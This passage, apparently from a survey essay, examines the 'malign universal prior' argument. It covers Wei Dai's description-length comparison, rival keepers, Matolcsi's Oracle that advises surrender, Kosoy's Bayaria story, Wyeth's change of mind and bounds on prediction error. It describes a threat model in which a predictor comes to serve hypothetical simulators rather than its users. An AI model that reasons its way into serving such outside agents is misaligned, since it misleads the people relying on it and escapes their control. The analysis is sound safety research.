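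This avoids objections that simulated people should get less weight than real ones. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) discusses several of these objections. Conscious experience might take a lot of computation to simulate and be useless to the simulators, in which case most simulated people would have none, and anyone who has experiences would have some evidence of living in the real world. Or a mind might count in proportion to the energy its computation uses. If a simulated mind were a million times as energy-efficient as a brain, it would count for a millionth as much, although a billion such minds would still outweigh one brain by a thousand to one.

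Neither discount applies to a zoo. Its inhabitants have ordinary brains that use ordinary amounts of energy, and the machine on the desk is as physical as any other. To exclude zoos, a predictor would have to rely on their history, namely that some civilization arranged them, and the machine has no direct evidence about that history.

Zoos also take more resources than simulations, but space is not the main constraint, since a galaxy contains something like a hundred billion stars. Matching the camera record is a more serious difficulty. If keepers only seed a planet and wait, its evolution and history will differ from Earth's, and nobody there will produce the same record. To match a long record, the keepers would have to assemble a planet with a particular past already in place, down to the memories of the person in the room. Taylor doesn't discuss how they would do this. The zoo is a good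 answer to the claim that copies are unreal, but it doesn't help the keepers know what to copy.

### Counting copies or pointing to one

Suppose the keepers succeed, and there are a trillion copies of the sealed room and one natural original. The odds that a given room is a copy seem to be a trillion to one, but that figure depends on a rule for turning numbers of copies into probabilities. Bostrom uses a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each situation, simulated or unsimulated, that someone cannot tell apart from the others. Taylor claims only that the aliens' message would get a high probability under "reasonable anthropic theories", meaning theories of how to reason about which observer one is, of which Bostrom's rule is the simplest.

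Bostrom counted simulations that our descendants might run of their ancestors. Turchin and colleagues argue that aliens could run them too, for instance to estimate how common civilizations are and so explain why they see no others. The number of copies would then not fall to zero even if humans went extinct or all decided not to simulate anyone. This helps Taylor's argument only a little, because aliens who simulate us out of curiosity may have no reason to interfere with anyone's sensor.

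It is also less clear than it looks what we should count. Turchin and colleagues borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about the Ebborians, creatures whose minds work in two dimensions but who have some thickness in a third. If somebody slices an Ebborian along its plane, there are two thinner creatures with the same thoughts, and the count has doubled although nothing new exists. In theory, somebody could split the electric charges in a computer in the same way. This is why Turchin and colleagues suggest measuring energy instead. A further problem is that an infinite universe may contain infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, and then there is no ratio to take. (They suggest counting only within the observable universe.)

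The universal prior has no such trouble, because it weighs programs and never counts observers. A program that predicts the data in one particular copy has to say which copy it means. Picking one out of a trillion takes up to about 40 bits, since $\log_2 10^{12}$ is 39.9. (Some copies take fewer. Number 1 has a short description, and so does number $10^{11}$.) Let $a$ be the number of bits needed for the keepers' universe and a rule for finding copies in it. Each copy then has a weight of about $2^{-(a+40)}$, and all of them together have

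$$10^{12} \times 2^{-(a+40)} \approx 2^{-a}$$

The number that picks out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits to specify, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Together, the copies therefore have about the same weight as a single copy that needed no number.

Adding more copies would not help. The weight $2^{-a}$ is the probability that coin flips produce the first $a$ bits of such a program, and nothing after those bits can make them more probable. When a commenter worried about civilizations that run trillions of simulations of us, Wyeth replied that such a civilization need not have a high prior weight and certainly doesn't gain a factor of a trillion over one that runs a single simulation.

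Taylor's conclusion therefore depends on how the naturalized predictor divides probability among the machines it might be. If it gives equal shares to all machines with the same history, keepers can get as much probability as they like by building more machines. If it weights machines by description length, building more mostly doesn't help.

### Wei Dai's comparison of lengths

"Mostly" is necessary because of an argument by Wei Dai, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes at length. Wei Dai imagines two deterministic universes with the same laws of physics $P$ and different starting conditions. In one of them, people on a natural planet use the predictor. In the other, a civilization has colonized everything and runs a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of that planet, complete with nanobots. Write $K(A)$ for the length of the shortest program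 that produces $A$, and $K(A \mid B)$ for the length needed when $B$ is already available. The natural planet then has a description of length

$$K(P) + K(I_o \mid P) + K(\text{planet} \mid P, I_o)$$

and one of the reconstructions has a description of length

$$K(P) + K(I_k \mid P) + K(\text{copy} \mid P, I_k)$$

where $I_o$ and $I_k$ are the two sets of starting conditions.

The first terms are identical, and the second terms should be similar because the keepers, their technology and their plans develop from $I_k$ and need no code of their own. The last term in each line is a pointer to one planet in a very large universe, and Wei Dai sees no reason for one pointer to be much longer than the other. So each reconstruction should weigh about as much as the natural planet, and the trillion reconstructions together about a trillion times as much.

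This and the arithmetic about 40 bits can both be correct, though they appear to conflict, because the result depends on how the program finds the planet. Suppose the universe contains $2^{80}$ planets and the only way to specify one is by its place in a complete list. Specifying any planet, natural or not, then takes 80 bits. One copy has a weight of $2^{-80}$, and a trillion copies have about $2^{-40}$ between them, so the extra copies give the keepers the full factor of a trillion.

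Suppose a 30-bit rule finds a copy directly, perhaps because the keepers have put an enormous marker next to it that the inhabitants cannot see. That single copy has a weight of $2^{-30}$, a thousand times the combined weight of the trillion copies on the list. If the keepers put markers next to all trillion copies, each needs 30 bits for the rule and up to 40 more for its number, so the total is again $2^{-30}$. Extra copies therefore help only when nothing makes them easy to find, and they can never save more bits than the pointer would have used.

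Wyeth's reply seems right for competent keepers, who would do better to make one conspicuous copy than a trillion obscure ones. But the natural planet might also have a short description, for example as one of the first places where somebody built a predictor. The comparison then depends on the lengths of the pointers to the copy and to the planet, which nobody has worked out.

Wei Dai's argument also assumes that civilizations at our stage become keepers reasonably often. Otherwise, universes with keepers would have much less combined weight than universes with people like us. Wei Dai thinks the number of simulations more than makes up for any shortfall. If one civilization in a thousand becomes a keeper, the shortfall is about 10 bits, which a factor of a trillion would easily cover. Without that factor, the keepers remain 10 bits behind. The near-equality of the lengths still matters,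 because a hypothesis that is only a few bits behind needs only a modest further advantage, such as the anthropic update, to outweigh its rival.

### What the keepers' universe has to be like

Most of these calculations assume that suitable keepers exist. Wyeth writes that the keepers' universe must be simple, or the program that describes it will be too long, and that intelligent life must evolve there. If the program instead specified intelligence directly, it could use the same code to point to the predictor in the users' world, and it would be shorter without the keepers.

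Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because Demski worries that a late moment takes too many bits to specify. The easy ways around this seem to conflict with the previous requirement. For example, a program could start with life already in place, but then it would have to include a description of life.

The inhabitants need a lot of computing power. They have to care very much about what happens in universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with keepers in other universes who have the same idea. The users' universe must be computable, and preferably simple, since otherwise the keepers would need far more simulations to be sure of including it. Its inhabitants, or their predictor, must also be able to reason about the keepers, at least roughly.

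Each requirement reduces the keepers' weight by the share of universes that fail it. If there were six independent requirements and one universe in ten met each, one in a million would meet them all, a loss of 20 bits. That is a lot by the standards of this dispute, though not obviously decisive. But the requirements are probably not independent. A universe with a very short description starts from a very small pattern, so it may take an enormous time to produce life, which makes it harder to meet the requirements for both simplicity and an early start. On the other hand, a universe where life has spread everywhere probably also has plenty of computing power.

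Keepers who run zoos in our own universe can satisfy this list more easily, because its physics already allows life and requires no extra bits. They need to care only about places beyond their reach, not about other universes. If they could travel to the natural Earth, they would hardly need to influence it through a predictor. If it is too far away, or in their past, they will never see any benefit from influencing it.

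Wyeth doesn't think any of these obstacles shows that the argument is logically flawed. But he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and he expects that even keepers who meet every condition would not start far ahead of the alternatives.

### Whether the attack is worth its cost

Although the universal prior ignores running time, the keepers' simulations use resources that they could put towards other things they value. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that they would therefore not run them, and replies that the resources needed are relatively fixed while the number of universes open to influence may be very large, so the benefits could be many times greater than the resources used. Some universes will also have much more computing power than others, and their inhabitants may need only a small share of it to study a simple universe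 like ours.

The keepers can reduce the computing power they need. Wei Dai notes that they can stop a simulation some time after interfering in it and reuse the hardware for a new one. Turchin and colleagues compare a simulation to a computer game, which draws only the walls that a player is looking at. A simulation of the sealed room might similarly model one person and a sensor in detail and the rest of the planet roughly. The keepers also do not need to run the simulation at the speed at which a program reads it. Xu describes a program that reads a cell in the Game of Life at every tick, which leaves far too little time to simulate Earth between readings. The keepers could compute the whole record first and broadcast it later, if their physics lets them control a cell that quickly.

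But shortcuts of this kind don't help if the record depends on fine historical detail, as Xu acknowledges. A simulation that only approximates the weather will soon get it wrong, along with everything that depends on it, and a camera pointed at a window will record the difference. The keepers would then need a very precise simulation of a long stretch of history. This looks like a better objection than the general one that simulations take too much computation, because the predictor discards a copy at the first definite error.

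The benefit also depends on the prior weight of the keepers' hypothesis. If it is 20 bits longer than the ordinary hypothesis, the keepers control only about a millionth of the prediction, but the simulation takes as many resources as it would if the two were equally long. Keepers in complicated universes would usually do better to use their resources at home. But the argument needs only the keepers in the simplest universes, who get the most influence for the same work.

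Xu mentions that keepers who take over another universe could also use it to influence the prior further, and so take over others. He thinks this effect might be quite strong or amount to nothing. A conquered universe with a longer description than the keepers' own would add little to the influence they already have.

### Rival keepers

If many civilizations try to influence the same prediction, their efforts might cancel out. They presumably want different things, so for each one pushing a decision one way, another should be pushing it the other way. They can foresee this, which gives them a reason not to start. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with length that the simplest universe with keepers may have most of the influence on any given version of the prior. Keepers with different values will also tend to care about different decisions, so there may be only one seriously trying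 to influence a particular decision.

Suppose there are nevertheless 100 civilizations with equal weight and conflicting aims. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%, so that each expects to get a hundredth of whatever is at stake. If they draw lots independently, nobody acts in about 37% of cases, exactly one civilization acts in another 37%, and two or more act and collide in the remaining 26%. Every civilization would be tempted to act more often. Xu expects them to resist for the reasons behind functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if its choice determined what all similar reasoners do. They might also form coalitions through acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they can predict one another. Wyeth is more doubtful, because keepers in computable universes cannot calculate the universal prior, which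 may make it hard for them to reason about each other at all.

Even without coordination, cancellation would not restore the ordinary prediction. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the next bit is a 1. Keepers have 99% of the weight, and half of them want a 1 and half a 0. The predictor then gives a 1 a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.504$$

The keepers have destroyed nearly all the information in the prediction, even though they have not pushed the decision in either direction. The problem is worse for longer outputs. If the predictor has to produce a page of text, a hundred rival keepers will write a hundred different pages, and these will not average out. Users who sample a page from the predictor will almost certainly get one that a keeper wrote.

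In a related objection, a commenter on Wyeth's post argued that if every possible kind of simulator exists somewhere, being in a simulation is no evidence about what the simulators want, so nobody could predict how they will interfere. Wyeth answered that if there is only one universe of the right kind, the predictor will predict its inhabitants' values, at least in principle. If there are several, their inhabitants may still share some values that make them push in the same direction. Wei Dai added that people in the users' universe would have strong reasons to study how the interventions are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel out.

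Competition could also reduce the returns until the attack is no longer worthwhile. Christiano accepts that this limits how many civilizations will try, but he argues that the number cannot fall to zero, because if nobody were attacking the prior, the first civilization to do so would gain a great deal of influence.

### A prior that nobody uses

Xu also raises the possibility that no civilization would try to influence the universal prior. If people conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to base decisions on it, that is some evidence that inhabitants of other universes will reason in the same way. Nobody would then use the prior, so no civilization could gain anything by influencing it. Mikulik doubted, for much the same reason, that keepers would put in the effort.

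Xu answers that the symmetry breaks if some civilizations overlook the danger or cannot coordinate to avoid it. He imagines a universe with so much computing power that somebody who discovered the prior could immediately start making decisions with a close approximation of it, before anyone had thought about keepers. A few such universes would give the keepers targets.

The outcome in which nobody attacks the prior because nobody uses it is also unstable. The prior is then safe to use, so a civilization that notices this has a reason to start. Once enough civilizations use it, attacking becomes worthwhile again. The likely result is some use and some attacks, at levels that depend on how valuable the predictions are and how much computation the simulations require. People who decide to run such a predictor also cannot rely on the symmetry. If their reasoning is evidence about what others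 will do, their decision to use the prior is evidence that others are using it too, and that keepers have something to gain by attacking it.

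## Whether believing in a simulation is an error

The predictor may be right to believe in keepers. If most situations that look like its own really are under somebody's control, a good reasoner should expect interference, and perhaps the people who rely on the predictor should expect it too. In that case, a better predictor will hold the belief more firmly. But the predictor may instead believe in keepers because its prior contains an assumption that its users know to be false, and then we can hope to build a predictor without that defect.

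### An Oracle without the universal prior

The clearest case for taking the belief at face value leaves out Solomonoff's prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each decision open to them. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with a neighbouring alien civilization. It asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve, ten years later, of the way humanity handled the crisis, first if it goes to war and then if it gives in. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust and very costly. The Oracle nevertheless predicts that the President is more likely to approve of giving in, for these reasons:

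1. A simulation of one Oracle at one moment of decision takes few resources, because it needs to contain only the Oracle and what the Oracle observes. For each real decision of this importance there could be millions of simulated ones, so the Oracle is probably in a simulation.
2. A natural motive for running such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way.
3. The Oracle can estimate what the keepers want. Human values turn out to be unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values more common, so the keepers more often favour the aliens.
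4. Keepers with that preference will show the Oracle an approving President if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.
5. Approval is therefore the more likely observation after giving in.

One commenter objected that an Oracle trusted with such a decision would hardly make such a basic error as thinking it was in a simulation. Matolcsi answered that this is not an error, because most beings like the Oracle are in simulations. He is much less confident in the later steps, and calls it speculative that most of these simulations exist to influence other Oracles.

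The universal prior comes in only at the end. In an infinite universe, "most" means nothing until somebody gives weights to the real and simulated Oracles. Matolcsi treats the universal prior as one way to do this. A moment gets less weight the more bits it takes to describe its universe, and less again the more bits it takes to find the moment inside that universe. (He finds the idea of weighting moments this way "very wacky". A friend who accepts it once told him that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited our souls, since it made our experiences easier to point to.)

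With these weights, the keepers need a simple universe and an easily described place for perhaps a single simulation, whereas without them they can live in a universe much like ours and run a great many. Matolcsi therefore thinks many of the usual disputes are irrelevant, such as whether civilizations can arise in very short programs. His version is easier to follow, but its factor of a million comes from counting copies, so that factor disappears under any rule that gives no extra weight to having more copies.

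### Where the Oracle's users go wrong

Matolcsi thinks the Oracle's users made a mistake in following it, even if it is right about its own situation. They may have good reason not to share its estimate. If they did share it, giving in might be reasonable, since people in a simulation also have an interest in what those running it do next.

In one thought experiment, a poor farmer lives on a border planet that humanity has just handed over. The farmer asks why a simulation's keepers would simulate a farmer's life in such detail if they only wanted to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has just heard. Both are reasoning correctly. A simulation built for the Oracle has to contain that sentence but not the farmer. The farmer's own experience is therefore strong evidence against this kind of simulation, but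 the Oracle doesn't have that evidence. So people need not share a predictor's beliefs about simulations, even if it reasons soundly.

Matolcsi mostly blames the decision to ask for a probability at all. A real decision about the border affects a large part of the universe for a very long time, while one in a small simulation affects very little. If there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, the chance that this decision is real is about one in a million. But if the real decision controls a billion times the resources of each simulated one, it has a thousand times as much at stake as all the simulated ones together, so anyone who cares about the total should act almost as if the simulations didn't exist. The Oracle's answer about probability was correct, but its users needed to weight each possibility by how much depended on it.

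When Matolcsi writes about simulations, he considers it quite likely that he is in a short one that will end when he finishes, because simulators may be especially interested in how people think about simulations. He would still refuse a \$100 bet on it, because the money would be worthless to him if he won.

This seems a good answer for people who want to do as much good as possible across all the places they might be. Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish people. Keepers might also offer rewards in a large simulation or in their own universe, which would change the expected values, but he regards that as a fair deal rather than a trick. A commenter raised the deeper difficulty that nobody can calculate an expected value without first giving probabilities to worlds. Matolcsi replied that small simulations can shift the probabilities by any amount without shifting the expected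 values, because so little depends on what happens in them.

Other commenters thought it was a bad Oracle, because its users wanted predictions about the real world and it gave them predictions that were accurate in simulations but terrible in reality. An Oracle designed to give true answers to its makers in the real universe would not need to perform well in a simulation. That may well be the right specification, but it requires a predictor that can represent the difference between reality and a simulation. The universal prior's hypotheses are programs that print bits, and nothing in such a program marks its output as real or simulated.

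### Estimates that nobody can check

Before he changed his mind about the original argument, Wyeth commented under Matolcsi's post that he didn't believe these considerations applied to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction. He found the arguments too informal, because intuitive estimates of description lengths can easily be wrong. But he welcomed the simpler version, which makes it obvious that no important step rests on a reliable calculation. He added that the original is no stronger, because nobody had turned its appeals to information theory into rigorous mathematics. Another commenter agreed that the arguments were very informal and could easily be wrong, but thought this was a reason to be very uncertain about the conclusion rather than to disbelieve it. In his reply, Matolcsi defended only the standard simulation argument, which he still finds strong enough to conclude that we are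 probably in a simulation.

The objection affects some steps more than others. The Oracle's first step is close to Bostrom's arithmetic and requires only a rough idea of how many simulations there are. The third step requires surveying the values of civilizations that nobody has observed. Several commenters thought such a survey was impossible, since keepers with almost any values would find it useful to run simulations.

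Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power could learn at least a little about the keepers' values, and that this would be enough. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9999% sure that it is in a simulation, and 51% of the keepers favour the aliens. The prospects of a real war then affect its answer by at most about one part in a million, while the keepers' slight preference makes approval two percentage points more likely if it gives in than if it refuses. He also suggested that all keepers, whatever else they want, might share the aim of getting people to hand power to an AI that works out what the keepers value and serves it. His reply to the claim that nothing can be known about the keepers is reasonable, but it still depends on the premise he trusts least, that influencing Oracles is a common enough reason for running simulations.

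### Surprise at being a sensor

Matolcsi's Oracle knows that it is an Oracle. The rival diagnosis is based on the universal prior's lack of any such knowledge. A predictor with this prior is Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses concern only its own stream of data and don't represent the predictor as a physical part of the world. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The prior gives no more reason to expect the output channel, which some authors call a bridge rule, to read from a camera than from a star or a cloud of dust.

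The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs bits to say that the data come from a sensor attached to a predictor. The keepers' hypothesis doesn't need those bits if the keepers imitate only such sensors. Suppose that, of Christiano's illustrative 50 bits, 30 pick out the sensors of predictors from all other possible sources of data, and the other 20 narrow these to the few whose predictions people will use for an important decision. If the keepers' universe takes 40 bits to describe, the keepers' hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the ordinary one, which puts it ahead by about a thousand to one.

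If we tell the predictor that it is a predictor running on a computer, the ordinary hypothesis no longer needs the 30 bits. It then takes 20 bits, while the keeper hypothesis takes 40, which makes the ordinary hypothesis about a million times more probable. The world and the data are the same as before. The Cartesian predictor favored the keeper hypothesis only because it treated its own existence as a remarkable coincidence.

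The system can't rule out being in a simulation by observing its surroundings. Its camera may show the laboratory, the computer and the cable between them, but the simulation hypothesis predicts the same images as the hypothesis that the laboratory is real, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.

On this accounting, only part of the anthropic update is an error. The remaining 20 bits are sound, because if keepers copy only important moments, then finding oneself at an important moment is evidence of keepers, much as a very good hand of cards is some evidence that the dealer is cheating. Even a predictor that represents itself perfectly well should take this evidence into account. If the keepers' universe took 15 bits instead of 40, the keepers would lead by 5 bits even after we corrected the Cartesian mistake.

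Christiano made a similar point in the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He agreed with Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, that keepers would lose one of their advantages if the predictor had no bridge rules. But they would still benefit from concentrating on decisions they can influence. He thought that ruling them out would probably require bringing decisions and their consequences into the method.

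The researcher John Wentworth was more hopeful. He noted that the guarantee on total loss helps only if some program on the predictor's list predicts well. Because the ideal predictor is uncomputable, a world whose events depend on its outputs is uncomputable too, and no program on the list describes it correctly. Researchers already knew that Solomonoff's method handles such worlds badly, and Wentworth expected the problem with keepers to disappear once they had a better way to treat predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano didn't see why it would. Even if a predictor had a better account of itself, keepers could be accurate wherever it gets feedback and interfere only in important decisions where it gets none.

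### The summoned reasoner of Bayaria

Kosoy contributed a review of Xu's post to that discussion. Xu treats the universal prior as strange and unintuitive, which suggests that a more sensible predictor might be safe. Kosoy thinks the problem is much more general, and she tells a story to show why.

Someone wakes without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards. The wizards' leader explains that this is the realm of Bayaria and that the wizards have summoned the newcomer, the Holy One, to close a weakness in the fabric of the cosmos before monsters come through it. The Holy One strongly wants to help whoever did the summoning, and is clever enough to learn the laws of this world and see that the repair will be easy. But the Holy One still has no explanation for being the Holy One rather than a wizard, a milkmaid, or a clump of water in the sea.

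The Holy One invents "metacosmology", the study of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life and what sorts of civilization arise in them. Many of these civilizations would be inclined to simulate a world like Bayaria from the Holy One's point of view. The simulation hypothesis adds nothing to what Bayaria's laws already explain, but it explains very well why the observer is the Holy One. So the Holy One concludes that the simulators did the real summoning, works out roughly what they want, and starts doing it. In an alternative ending, the Holy One predicts how the simulators will alter the simulation, which is the case that matters for a predictor.

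Kosoy draws three conditions from the story:

- The reasoner prefers simple explanations.
- It is Cartesian, so its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions.
- It has enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology, at least in outline.

The conditions do not include computing Solomonoff's uncomputable sum. The Holy One never simulates another universe in full and needs only rough statistics about other universes. Kosoy argues that any powerful reasoner must prefer simple explanations, so we can't remove that condition. A defence that relied on the reasoner's limited capability would work only until somebody built a more capable system. The remaining condition is the Cartesian assumption, and Kosoy has proposed a formal way to do without it.

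Kosoy offers the story as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later. The Holy One's question is persuasive, since a Cartesian reasoner does have to explain its own viewpoint. The answer is less persuasive, because metacosmology might show that such simulations are rare or that simulators' aims are too varied to act on, and Kosoy simply assumes that it doesn't. Replacing an uncomputable prior with a clever reasoner makes the threat more general, but we still lack estimates of how common such simulations are and how much simulators' aims vary.

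### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to resist the argument because he thought the universal prior was a proper way to reason, so a belief in keepers that followed from it could not be the result of an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he says he gave up part of this view after conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sam Eisenstat finally found an explanation that made sense to him.

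Wyeth already knew that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer, but he later gave this fact more importance. We know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, so a prior that leaves this out is mistaken, and a security-minded person should expect that somebody can exploit the mistake. Wyeth thinks this reasoning could have led him to take the argument seriously much sooner.

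Wyeth compares the predictor to someone who believes that mind is separate from matter and hears an argument for God. According to the argument, it is unlikely that you would be a conscious being instead of a rock, so perhaps a conscious being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. In that case, you would need to find out what He wants, or He may overturn the natural order. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists", and notes that Descartes, in a sense, tried to argue it.

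The rock corresponds to the star or the dust cloud, and overturning the natural order corresponds to altering the data. The argument fails for most of us because a rock would never have asked the question. But the comparison is unfair to the keepers in one respect. It takes many bits to specify a creator whose intelligence has to be written into the hypothesis. Keepers evolve from simple laws, so their intelligence needs no separate description, and Occam's razor counts much less against them than against God.

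Wyeth originally thought Solomonoff induction would reject this sort of argument. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than a person might, because it begins with the "(apparently inappropriate) surprise" of being inside a robot. In a way the surprise is appropriate, because no computer in our universe can run the ideal predictor.

After the change of mind, Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. The guess rests partly on the many conditions that the keepers have to meet, and partly on a counting argument. Pivotal moments have short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited. For example, at most about 2.1 million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. A predictor that makes one forecast a second makes about 31.5 million in a year, so at most one forecast in 15 could fall at such a moment in the first year,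 and at most one in 1,500 over a century. Each time a pivotal moment passes without interference, the predictor gives the keepers less weight. Wyeth concedes that this process is slow and that worry about keepers could influence predictions for many years, especially around important events, which is little reassurance to people whose important decision comes early.

The lack of an account of embeddedness affects more than prediction. AIXI is an idealized agent that uses the universal prior to choose the actions that promise the most reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to formalize the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world, and to prove that they occur. When Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization, in July 2026, their list of unsettled problems still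 included how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

### Whether seeing the flaw would help

A commenter on Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument about metacosmology. Even if everything inside the argument pointed to a simulation, the commenter would still have a large doubt about whether it made sense to reason about such things. Kosoy answered that this difficulty comes from not knowing any metacosmology. If the theory explained the exact values of certain physical constants as the values that simulators like to simulate, and no other explanation existed, Kosoy argued, it would be much easier to be confident.

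Evidence of that kind would concern the world, unlike the Holy One's, so the milkmaid could use it just as well, and a reasoner with no Cartesian assumption could accept it. Believing in a simulation is therefore not an error in itself. The Holy One's error is to think that being the Holy One needs a cosmic explanation.

The ideal predictor also can't have the commenter's doubt. A person may distrust an argument for keepers, but the ideal predictor only adds up the weights of programs. If the keepers' programs have a 30-bit advantage, it gives odds of about a billion to one in their favor, without allowing for the possibility that it reasoned badly. A real system would have to estimate the weights and might be less certain of them.

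The commenter then raised a better objection. If Kosoy can see what is wrong with the Holy One's inference, a system at least as clever should see it too, or it could read her review. But the predictor's forecasts depend on the weights of its hypotheses, and understanding an argument need not change those weights. If the review appears in the predictor's data, the ordinary hypothesis predicts its text, but so does the hypothesis that keepers are imitating a world in which Kosoy wrote it. The ratio of their weights therefore stays the same. The predictor could correctly forecast that everyone who reads the review will agree with it, and still expect the keepers to interfere on the day of the important decision.

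People discussing Wyeth's post raised the same problem in a different way. One suggested that a reasoner could refuse on principle to do what simulators want, which would leave them with no motive to simulate it. Another replied that any such policy needs a model of the situation, and that model comes from the prior. Malign hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs about the world to the system that holds them, and any suspicion that they are malign would also come from the prior.

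The commenter under Kosoy's review had anticipated some of this, arguing that if people's priors lead them to reject the keepers' story, a machine with human-like priors should reject it too. Kosoy replied that how convincing the story is depends on who hears it. It may convince the Holy One but not the milkmaid, because nobody would target a milkmaid. People who reject the story may therefore do so because of their position rather than because they have a better prior.

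Kosoy allows that a Cartesian system might learn to reason as part of the physical world. One of its hypotheses could be a reasoner of that kind, which the system would come to trust because it predicts well. She wonders whether people do science this way, which might explain why they took so long to stop putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. But the inner reasoner has to be computationally simpler than the system that contains it, so it performs less well. It also has its own goal, to keep its weight as a hypothesis, and Kosoy suspects that the users would then face another agent whose aims differ from theirs, in addition to the keepers.

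## How the belief would change a prediction

In the sealed room, the keeper hypothesis and the ordinary hypothesis agree on the sensor's whole record and differ only on what comes next. Suppose the person inside will end the year by recommending plan A or plan B, and the people outside want the answer today. The ordinary hypothesis predicts A with certainty. The keepers want the people outside to choose B, and the keeper hypothesis gives B a probability of 0.99. (The other 1% allows for keepers who leave the answer alone.) If the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the keepers, A gets a probability of

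$$\frac{8}{9} \times 0.01 + \frac{1}{9} \times 1 = 0.12$$

The predictor gives B the other 88%, and the people outside start on plan B.

If the room is real and nobody has tampered with it, the person comes out a year later and recommends A. The loss on that forecast is $-\log_2 0.12$, or about 3 bits. The keeper hypothesis gave A a probability of 0.01, so its odds fall from 8:1 to 0.08:1, and the ordinary hypothesis is now favored 12.5:1. This is a large correction, but it comes after plan B has been under way for a year.

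The keepers don't have to run a simulation for this to happen. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that the harm comes from the local system's own model of the keepers. The ideal outcome for the keepers is that the system expects simulations they never run.

The keepers could influence people even if the predictor considered their hypothesis less likely than the alternative. If the odds were 8 to 1 against them, the predictor would give B only 11%, and people who took the likelier answer would still choose A. But people who sampled a page of text from the predictor would get the keepers' page about one time in nine. People who asked about the risk of a disaster might abandon a good plan because of an 11% chance that only the keeper hypothesis supports.

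The question itself can also raise the odds the predictor gives to being in a simulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which studies how to get useful work out of systems that only predict, warns that asking a predictor to assume something unlikely may make it suspicious, because a lucky coincidence is easy to arrange in a simulation. For example, users might ask what the person would write if a random bit generator first printed twenty zeros in a row. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the chance of that is about one in a million. If the keepers knew the users would ask this and were certain to supply the zeros, the assumption would multiply the odds of a simulation by about a million, taking them from a thousand to one against to a thousand to one in favor. Most keepers would have no reason to print zeros, so the real factor should be smaller, but the question would still raise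 the odds.

### What the total-loss bound allows

In the earlier example, the predictor's total loss could exceed that of the ordinary hypothesis by at most 300 bits. An error like the one above adds 3.06 bits, so the predictor could make 98 such errors, and over a million forecasts they would barely change its average loss. Hutter (2007) writes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that, for someone who has made a fixed number of observations, total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

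However, the bound doesn't imply that 98 errors will happen. Sterkenburg's proof works from any starting point, so we can apply it again just before the person answers, using the current weights. The ordinary hypothesis now has a ninth of the weight, so from here on the predictor can lose at most $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, more than that hypothesis does, and one error uses up nearly all of this.

To cause 98 errors, the keepers would need an initial lead of almost 300 bits, and their weight would have to follow a peculiar pattern. Keepers who interfere at the first pivotal moment would need about eight times the weight of everything else combined, those who interfere at the second would need about eight times the weight of everything left at that point, and so on for all 98. That seems very unlikely. But the keepers may want only a single error at a well-chosen moment, which requires only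 a small lead.

Loss in bits is also a poor measure of how much the keepers have said. Suppose A and B are whole pages of text. As before, the true page gets a probability of 12%, so its total loss is about 3 bits however long it is. Almost all of that loss falls on the first place where the pages differ. The keepers' page is ruled out from then on, but the people outside had already read all of it a year earlier.

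A bound on the number of errors is reassuring when each error does limited harm and people can start again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), on systems that learn to imitate a demonstrator, notes that outside environments that restart, "one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events". In comments on Arbital, Christiano says that if a system makes only a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, people can limit the total damage by correcting each one with what really happened. But he calls the requirement that a few errors never do serious harm a very hard constraint, because the same error may occur in every prediction system at once and continue until somebody intervenes. If a thousand copies of the predictor answer important questions on the same morning, all their answers can be wrong before any copy learns from the others.

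Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about this. One was comfortable with a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor because its total error is bounded. The other answered that agents inside the prior also predict very well on average, stay far below the bound, and can choose when to make deliberate errors. This commenter tentatively offered \$400 for a post showing that error bounds rule such agents out. The arithmetic above supports the second commenter's view that the bound doesn't exclude these agents, but it also shows that they can't make such errors very often.

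### How long the belief lasts

In the worked example, one failed prediction reduced the weight of the keepers' hypothesis by a factor of 100 because the hypothesis specified a date. A hypothesis in which the keepers might act at any of many moments loses weight more slowly. Wyeth suggests combining these possibilities into a single hypothesis, in which the predictor is in a simulation with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention.

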